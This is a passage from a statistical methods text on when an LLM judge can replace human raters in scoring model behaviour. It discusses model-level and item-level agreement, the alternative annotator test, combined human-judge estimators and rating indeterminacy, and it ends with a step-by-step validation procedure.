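Gao, Liu and colleagues measured this by computing *τ* only for pairs of systems with similar Chatbot Arena ratings. They kept only pairs whose confidence intervals from the human votes did not overlap, so that noise in the votes couldn't explain low agreement. Agreement fell sharply for almost all the judges. For GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval prompts, *τ* dropped by .25 for pairs within about 40 rating points of each other. On Arena's scale, a 40-point lead means people prefer the higher-rated system about 56% of the time.

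Restriction of range explains much of the fall in correlation. If a judge correlates with people at .90 over all systems, the earlier formula for selected samples gives only about .53 over a group with 30% of the spread. If that group has four systems and the true correlation is .53, the measured correlation would be negative by chance about a quarter of the time. The negative correlations among the best translation systems are therefore less surprising, and could occur even if the automatic scores were not especially bad at judging good translations.

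LLM and human labels can agree less on the order of the top systems than on the ranking as a whole, which matters to someone choosing the best system. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared rankings of search systems and found much lower agreement with measures that give more weight to disagreements near the top than with Kendall's *τ*. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, *τ* was .79 to .87 with LLM labels, yet some of the judges changed the order of the top four systems several times. Part of this instability may come from the score, which is the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, so one changed label can move it by 10 percentage points.

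The choice of systems can also lower the correlation even when the systems vary widely in quality. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared search systems that use LLMs with six artificial rankings built from the human labels, one perfect and five with deliberate errors. On the artificial rankings alone, three Gemini judges reached a *τ* of .60 on one set of queries and .87 on another. Adding the search systems lowered *τ* to between .03 and .14.

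The judges overrated the systems that use LLMs. On the first set of queries, the perfect ranking scored .89 with human labels and .86 with the Gemini 1.5 Pro judge, while a system based on Gemini 1.5 Flash scored .75 and .95. The comparison is somewhat biased against the judges, because the same human labels were used to build and score the artificial rankings, so any mistakes in the labels favoured those rankings. But it shows why a high correlation on one set of systems may not hold when a different kind of system is added.

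## When an LLM judge can replace human raters

Whether an LLM judge can replace human raters depends on what the ratings are for. A judge that misreads many single answers may still rank models correctly, and one that overrates a particular developer's models may still sort each model's answers from frank to guarded. Most behavioural ratings serve one of four uses, which need different checks:

| Use | What the judge has to get right | Statistic | Human ratings to compare with |
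|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking clearly different models | The order of the averages | Model-level correlation | Averages for many models, and ideally a second human panel |
| Comparing two close versions | The direction of one difference | Average difference on the same prompts | Ratings of both versions |
| Estimating a model's level or rate | The score itself | Average gap between judge and people, and item-level correlation | A random sample of that model's responses |
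| Deciding about one response | Each rating | Item-level agreement, compared with one person's | Three or more people per response |

### Ranking clearly different models

An LLM judge's errors on single responses have little effect on a ranking of models unless they favour particular models, so the model-level correlation is the one to check. A correlation of .63 is hard to interpret until we know how closely a second group of human raters would have agreed with the first.

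The reliability of the human averages estimates how well two human panels of the same size would correlate. In the 25-model study, the judges' averages correlated with people's at .63 for guardedness, and a second human panel would have reached about .62. The judges also did better than a second panel would have on boldness, responsiveness and verbosity, but worse on deference. With 25 models, none of these differences is reliable. Still, they suggest that for four of the five traits, a developer would lose little by using the judges instead of repeating the human study at the same size. The judges have an advantage because they rated 100 responses per model and people rated about 12, and a much larger human panel would be harder to match.

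An LLM judge needs to be compared with human raters even when it agrees with other LLM judges. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, used GPT-5.4 mini to grade exam answers from 12 AI systems. Five other judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order (their Spearman correlations with GPT-5.4 mini were .92 to .97). But human reviewers graded only 15 of the AI-written answers, too few to rank 12 systems. Because the judges might share a bias, we can't tell from their agreement whether people would rank the systems the same way.

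### Comparing two close versions

A developer comparing a new version of a model with the old one needs to know the direction of a single difference, which is often small. A high correlation between judge and human scores across many models is little evidence that the judge will get that direction right. The judge's bias cancels out if it affects both versions equally, which is plausible when the same developer made both. But a new version often writes longer or differently formatted answers, and this affects some judges' scores.

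*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's pairwise verdicts alone cannot separate the quality of a response from the judge's preference for how it is presented. A developer can test for such a preference with a few trusted labels. In the paper's tests of fifteen judges, cheap judges strongly preferred longer responses and frontier judges showed no preference for length, so a developer can't assume that a given judge has this bias or lacks it.

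A judge can even rank models in exactly the reverse order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for questions with two possible answers, when the judge's own answers serve as the key. If every model correctly answers every question the judge does, the best model gets the lowest score, because a model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Behavioural ratings have no answer key, but a judge could similarly penalise an improvement it doesn't recognise, such as a more tactful refusal.

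People therefore need to rate both versions on the same prompts, without knowing which version wrote each answer. Suppose the difference between the human scores for the two answers has a standard deviation of 1 point across prompts. A study then needs about 196 prompts to detect an average difference of 0.2 points 80% of the time.

### Estimating a level or a rate

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are over-cautious. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with people on 90% of the answers and still estimate this share up to 10 percentage points too high or too low. The estimate is 10 points too high if all the judge's mistakes are false alarms, and correct if false alarms and misses are equally common. Since this balance can differ between models, 90% agreement guarantees that two models are ranked correctly only if their shares differ by more than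 20 points.

One remedy is to measure the two kinds of mistake separately. If a judge flags 80% of the answers that people call over-cautious and 10% of the others, and it flags 20% of a model's answers overall, the estimated share is

$$\frac{.20-.10}{.80-.10}=.14$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these two rates in its estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output, because a judge that recognizes blunt refusals may miss polite ones, and models differ in which kind they produce.

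### Combining human and judge ratings

A developer can also use the judge on every response and people on a random subset, then combine the two sets of ratings. The combined estimator takes the judge's average over all responses and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the subset:

$$\hat\mu=\bar y_{\text{all}}+(\bar x_{\text{sub}}-\bar y_{\text{sub}})$$

Suppose an LLM judge's guardedness scores average 2.40 over 2,500 responses. On the 300 responses that people also rated, the judge's scores average 2.50 and the human ratings average 2.10. The judge scores those responses 0.40 points too high on average, so we subtract 0.40 from 2.40 and estimate an average of 2.00 for the whole collection. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, as long as the 300 responses were chosen at random.

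The same numbers can be read another way. The judge scored the subset 0.10 points higher than the whole collection, which suggests that the subset happens to contain slightly more guarded answers than usual. The estimator lowers the human average to allow for this. How far to lower it should depend on how well the judge tracks single responses, so a better version adds a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\bar x_{\text{sub}}+\lambda\,(\bar y_{\text{all}}-\bar y_{\text{sub}})$$

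The best weight is $\lambda = r\,\sigma_x/\sigma_y$, where $r$ is the item-level correlation and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores. With an $r$ of .60 and equal spreads, the estimate is $2.10+.60\times(2.40-2.50)=2.04$. If people rated $n$ of $T$ responses, its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{n}\left[1-r^2\left(1-\frac{n}{T}\right)\right]$$

The first factor is the variance of the human average alone, and the bracket gives the judge's effect on that variance. Dorner and colleagues give an equivalent formula that uses the judge's average over only the responses people did not rate.

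For 300 human-rated responses out of 2,500, the formula gives:

| Item-level *r* | Reduction in variance | Number of human-rated responses with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| .14 (deference) | 2% | 305 |
| .50 | 22% | 385 |
| .60 (guardedness) | 32% | 439 |
| .90 | 71% | 1,045 |

Item-level agreement therefore matters even to someone who only wants an average. For deference, 2,500 judge ratings improve the estimate about as much as five more human-rated responses would. Without the weight ($\lambda = 1$) and with equal spreads, the judge's deference ratings would raise the estimate's variance by 63%.

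The correlation has to hold within the population whose average the developer is estimating. The .60 comes from responses that Contreras selected partly by judge score, and it might be nearer .50 in a random sample. For one model's average, $r$ is the correlation among that model's own responses, which excludes differences between models. To compare two versions, the estimator uses the difference between their scores on each prompt, and $r$ is the correlation between the human and judge differences. If that correlation is .50 and judge ratings are unlimited, the study needs human ratings on 147 prompts instead of 196.

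Better statistical methods can't make up for a weak judge. Even unlimited judge ratings reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of $1/(1-r^2)$. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model under test, no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels by more than half. Their proof covers scores that are either right or wrong, and a slightly weaker version holds when the judge gives graded scores. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

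Caution and deference have no answer key, so it is hard to say whether a judge meets this condition for them, but the formula still applies. Halving the number of human labels requires an item-level correlation of at least .71. The correlation of .60 for guardedness allows a reduction of at most 36%.

### Comparing the judge with one rater at a time

A judge can be good enough to rate single responses without matching the human average perfectly, because no individual rater matches it perfectly either. A leave-one-rater-out comparison shows how close a person gets. Researchers exclude one rater, average the others' ratings, and measure how well the excluded rater agrees with that average. They repeat this for every rater, then measure how well the judge agrees with the same averages.

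Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, used this method for conversations between clinicians and simulated patients. The raters scored how well the clinician empowered the patient, spoke explicitly and showed empathy. One set of human ratings came from standardized patients, the actors who play patients in medical training, and four came from third-party raters who could watch recordings. The judge was GPT-5.4, which read only the transcripts. For the overall score, the results were:

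| Rater | *r* with the others' average | ICC(A,1) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party rater 2 | .825 | .744 | .128 |
| Third-party rater 0 | .806 | .780 | .111 |
| GPT-5.4 | .759 | .746 | .106 |
| Standardized patients | .680 | .633 | .155 |
| Third-party rater 3 | .642 | .638 | .126 |
| Third-party rater 1 | .625 | .596 | .145 |

GPT-5.4 ranked third on correlation and second on the ICC, which puts it in the upper range of the human raters. Its ICC was almost as high as its correlation, so it was not much stricter or more lenient than people.

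The comparison slightly favours the judge, because its reference was the average of five sets of ratings and each person's was the average of four. Based on the correlations in the table, this should add only about .01 to the judge's correlation. When Hasan and colleagues left out the standardized patients, the judge's correlation with the other four raters was .719. They also chose GPT-5.4 from ten combinations of model and reasoning setting by comparing them with the same human ratings, so its result is probably a little better than it would be on new conversations.

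The judge agreed with human raters much more on some skills than on others, which the overall score doesn't show. Its correlation with the human average was .799 for empowering the patient, .670 for empathy and .426 for explicitness. The leave-one-rater-out figures cover only the overall score, so we can't tell whether a human rater would have matched the other raters more closely on explicitness than the judge did.

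Hasan and colleagues then used the judge to score 59 participants in two sessions. The average overall score rose by .068, from .403 to .471, which is less than the judge's average error on one conversation (.106). The judge's scores are therefore a poor guide to whether one trainee improved, though they can measure a group's improvement.

### The alternative annotator test

A leave-one-rater-out table doesn't say when a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result:

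1. At least three people and the judge rate the same responses. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 responses.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, for each response, whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
3. Let $\rho_f$ be the share of responses on which the judge is at least as close, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the person is. A *t*-test checks whether $\rho_f$ is significantly higher than $\rho_h-\varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
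4. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects the *p*-values for the number of tests.
5. The winning rate, $\omega$, is the share of people whom the judge beats in this sense. The judge passes if $\omega$ is at least .5.

Suppose three people score an answer 2, 3 and 4 for caution, and the judge gives it a 3. If we compare the judge and the person who gave a 2 against the other two people, the judge's typical distance from their scores (the root mean square difference) is 0.71 points and the person's is 1.58, so the judge is closer. Repeating the comparison for the other two people, the judge is closer than the person who gave a 4 and ties with the person who gave a 3.

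Calderon and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of .2 for experts, .15 for skilled raters and .1 for crowd workers. This choice can decide the result, since almost every LLM they tested failed when $\varepsilon$ was below .05 and almost every one passed when it was above .3.

A judge can also fail only because the study has too few responses. For example, a judge might be exactly as good as each of three skilled raters, so that in each comparison the judge is closer on 35% of responses, the person is closer on 35%, and they tie on the rest. With 100 responses, each *p*-value would typically be about .04, which is too high to survive the correction, so the judge would fail. With 200 responses, each would typically be about .006, and the judge would pass.

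The test can also be too easy when most responses get the same score. On SummEval, experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency with the source article. Mistral 7B passed on consistency because it also gave mostly top scores, even though the correlation between its scores and human scores across all four qualities was only .12. Guardedness ratings could have the same problem if most responses get the lowest score, since a judge that always gave that score would usually be close to the human raters. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to responses with rare scores.

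Weak human raters make the test easier too, so a study should report how well they agreed with one another.

### Ratings of emotional support

One of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used resembles the behavioural ratings in this field. Four experts assessed the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each beat three of the four experts ($\omega = .75$) and passed. The other four LLMs each beat at most one expert.

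All six LLMs passed on sensitivity, one of the ten qualities that the experts rated, but none passed on four of the others. The LLMs did worst where a rater needs emotional intelligence or an understanding of the young person's situation. Someone who tested only sensitivity would have wrongly concluded that LLMs can assess emotional support in general.

Changing the prompt also changed the outcome, in opposite directions for different judges. Calderon and colleagues added four scored examples to the prompt and tested the judges on repeated samples of three experts and 100 judgments. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average winning rate rose from .02 to .61, while GPT-4o's fell from .55 to .03. A pass therefore applies only to the judge, prompt and quality that were tested.

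### The German legal benchmark

Nagl and colleagues applied the alternative annotator test to 45 exam answers. People wrote 15 unaided and 15 with AI help, and AI systems wrote the rest. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each answer without knowing who wrote it. On the human-written answers, GPT-5.4 mini's grades correlated at .76 with the reviewers' average, and the model passed the test with a winning rate of .60. On the AI-written answers, the correlation was .64 and the winning rate was 0, so it failed. The other five judges also had lower winning rates on the AI-written answers.

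Both results are uncertain. Each reviewer graded on average about 18 human-written answers and nine AI-written ones, well short of the recommended 50 to 100. Nagl and colleagues say the pass is not established, because the 95% interval for the winning rate runs from .15 to .95. The failure may reflect the small sample, since even a judge as good as the reviewers would probably have failed with nine answers per reviewer. The interval for the correlation of .64 is also wide, from about .19 to .87.

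This is still a problem for the benchmark, because it uses the judge mainly on AI-written answers, where the evidence for the judge is weakest. Over all 45 answers, however, the judge's average grade was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average on a scale from 0 to 100, although its grade for a typical answer differed from theirs by 10.8 points. The judge could therefore estimate the average grade of a set of similar answers, but a student appealing an individual grade would want a human reviewer.

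### When each person rates only a few responses

The alternative annotator test needs at least 30 responses per rater for its *t*-test, and the raters have to rate some of the same responses. Many studies of model behaviour don't meet these conditions. In the 25-model study, for example, each person rated six responses.

*AltRA-Test* proposes a version of the test for such data. It draws three human ratings for each response and computes Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and computes alpha again. It repeats this many times on resampled responses. The judge passes if alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha) in at least 95% of the repetitions. If the human alpha is .40, for example, it can fall by .06, so alpha with the judge included must be at least .34.

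By this test, replacing human raters with an LLM judge is often unjustified. Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, judges passed in 35% of the combinations tested, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. None passed on ratings of persuasiveness, where the human raters' alpha was .31 and substituting a judge's ratings lowered it to between .01 and .18. One dataset of images had known correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. Of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

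The margin grows as people disagree more, so a judge that answers at random can pass when human agreement is very low. In simulations this happened only when alpha was below .1, and *AltRA-Test* recommends the test only when alpha is at least .2. Alpha for single ratings estimates roughly the same quantity as the reliability of one person's rating. In the 25-model study, only guardedness and verbosity came near .2. For deference, a developer would need clearer rating statements before testing whether a judge can replace a person.

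### When several ratings are defensible

Agreement can be low even when raters are careful and hold the same views, because more than one score can fit a reply. A reply that criticises the user's plan for the steak but leaves the decision to the user could reasonably get a 2 or a 3 for deference, and a single rater may find both acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most studies still make raters choose one score, and people and LLM judges may choose differently.

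In this invented example, people and two LLM judges label an answer as deferential ("yes") or not ("no"). The judges' percentages are shares of repeated runs. When forced to choose one label, people who find both reasonable always choose "no", and judge A always outputs "yes".

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 60% |
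| Both are reasonable | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Says "yes" when forced to choose | 40% | 70% | 40% |

Seventy per cent of people accept "yes" here. Judge A accepts it in 70% of its runs and judge B in only 40%, so judge A agrees with people about the answer, even though judge B appears to match them perfectly. The difference matters to a company that wants to review any answer most people would accept as deferential.

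Guerdan and colleagues found the same problem in experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight LLMs. For toxicity, the usual method, in which each rater must choose one label, ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When the comparison allowed for every label a rater considered reasonable, Mistral Small was best, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

They also prove that when raters must choose one label, their choices aren't enough to determine which labels they found reasonable unless the instructions say how to label unclear cases. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels fit. Another is to let people and the judge mark every score they would accept. The developer can then decide how to handle the unclear answers, for instance by sending them to review.

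### A validation procedure

A developer who wants to use an LLM judge for a behavioural trait could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the use and the largest acceptable error before looking at any judge scores. An acceptable error might be 0.2 points on a model's average, or a margin of $\varepsilon = .15$ for decisions about single responses.
2. Have a few people rate about 20 responses and mark every score they would accept. If they often mark several, or their agreement is below about .2, rewrite the statement and try again.
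3. Draw a random sample from the models and prompts that the judge will rate. To include enough rare cases, such as clearly guarded answers, sample them at a known higher rate and correct for it with weights.
4. Match the human ratings to the use. Decisions about single responses need at least three people for each of 100 to 200 responses. For averages, spread the ratings over more responses, with a second rating on some of them.
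5. Choose the judge, its prompt and its scored examples on one part of the human ratings, and test it on the rest. Otherwise the best of ten candidates will look better than it is.
6. Compute the statistic for the intended use, with a confidence interval, and the same statistic for one person or a second human panel. Do this separately for each trait, and look for models or developers that the judge scores too high or too low.
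7. If the judge passes, use it for that trait and that purpose only. If it fails, people can keep rating a random subset, and the combined estimator will take whatever information the judge's scores contain. That works for averages and rates, but decisions about single responses have to stay with people.
8. Have people rate a new sample when the judge's version changes or a new kind of model joins the comparison.
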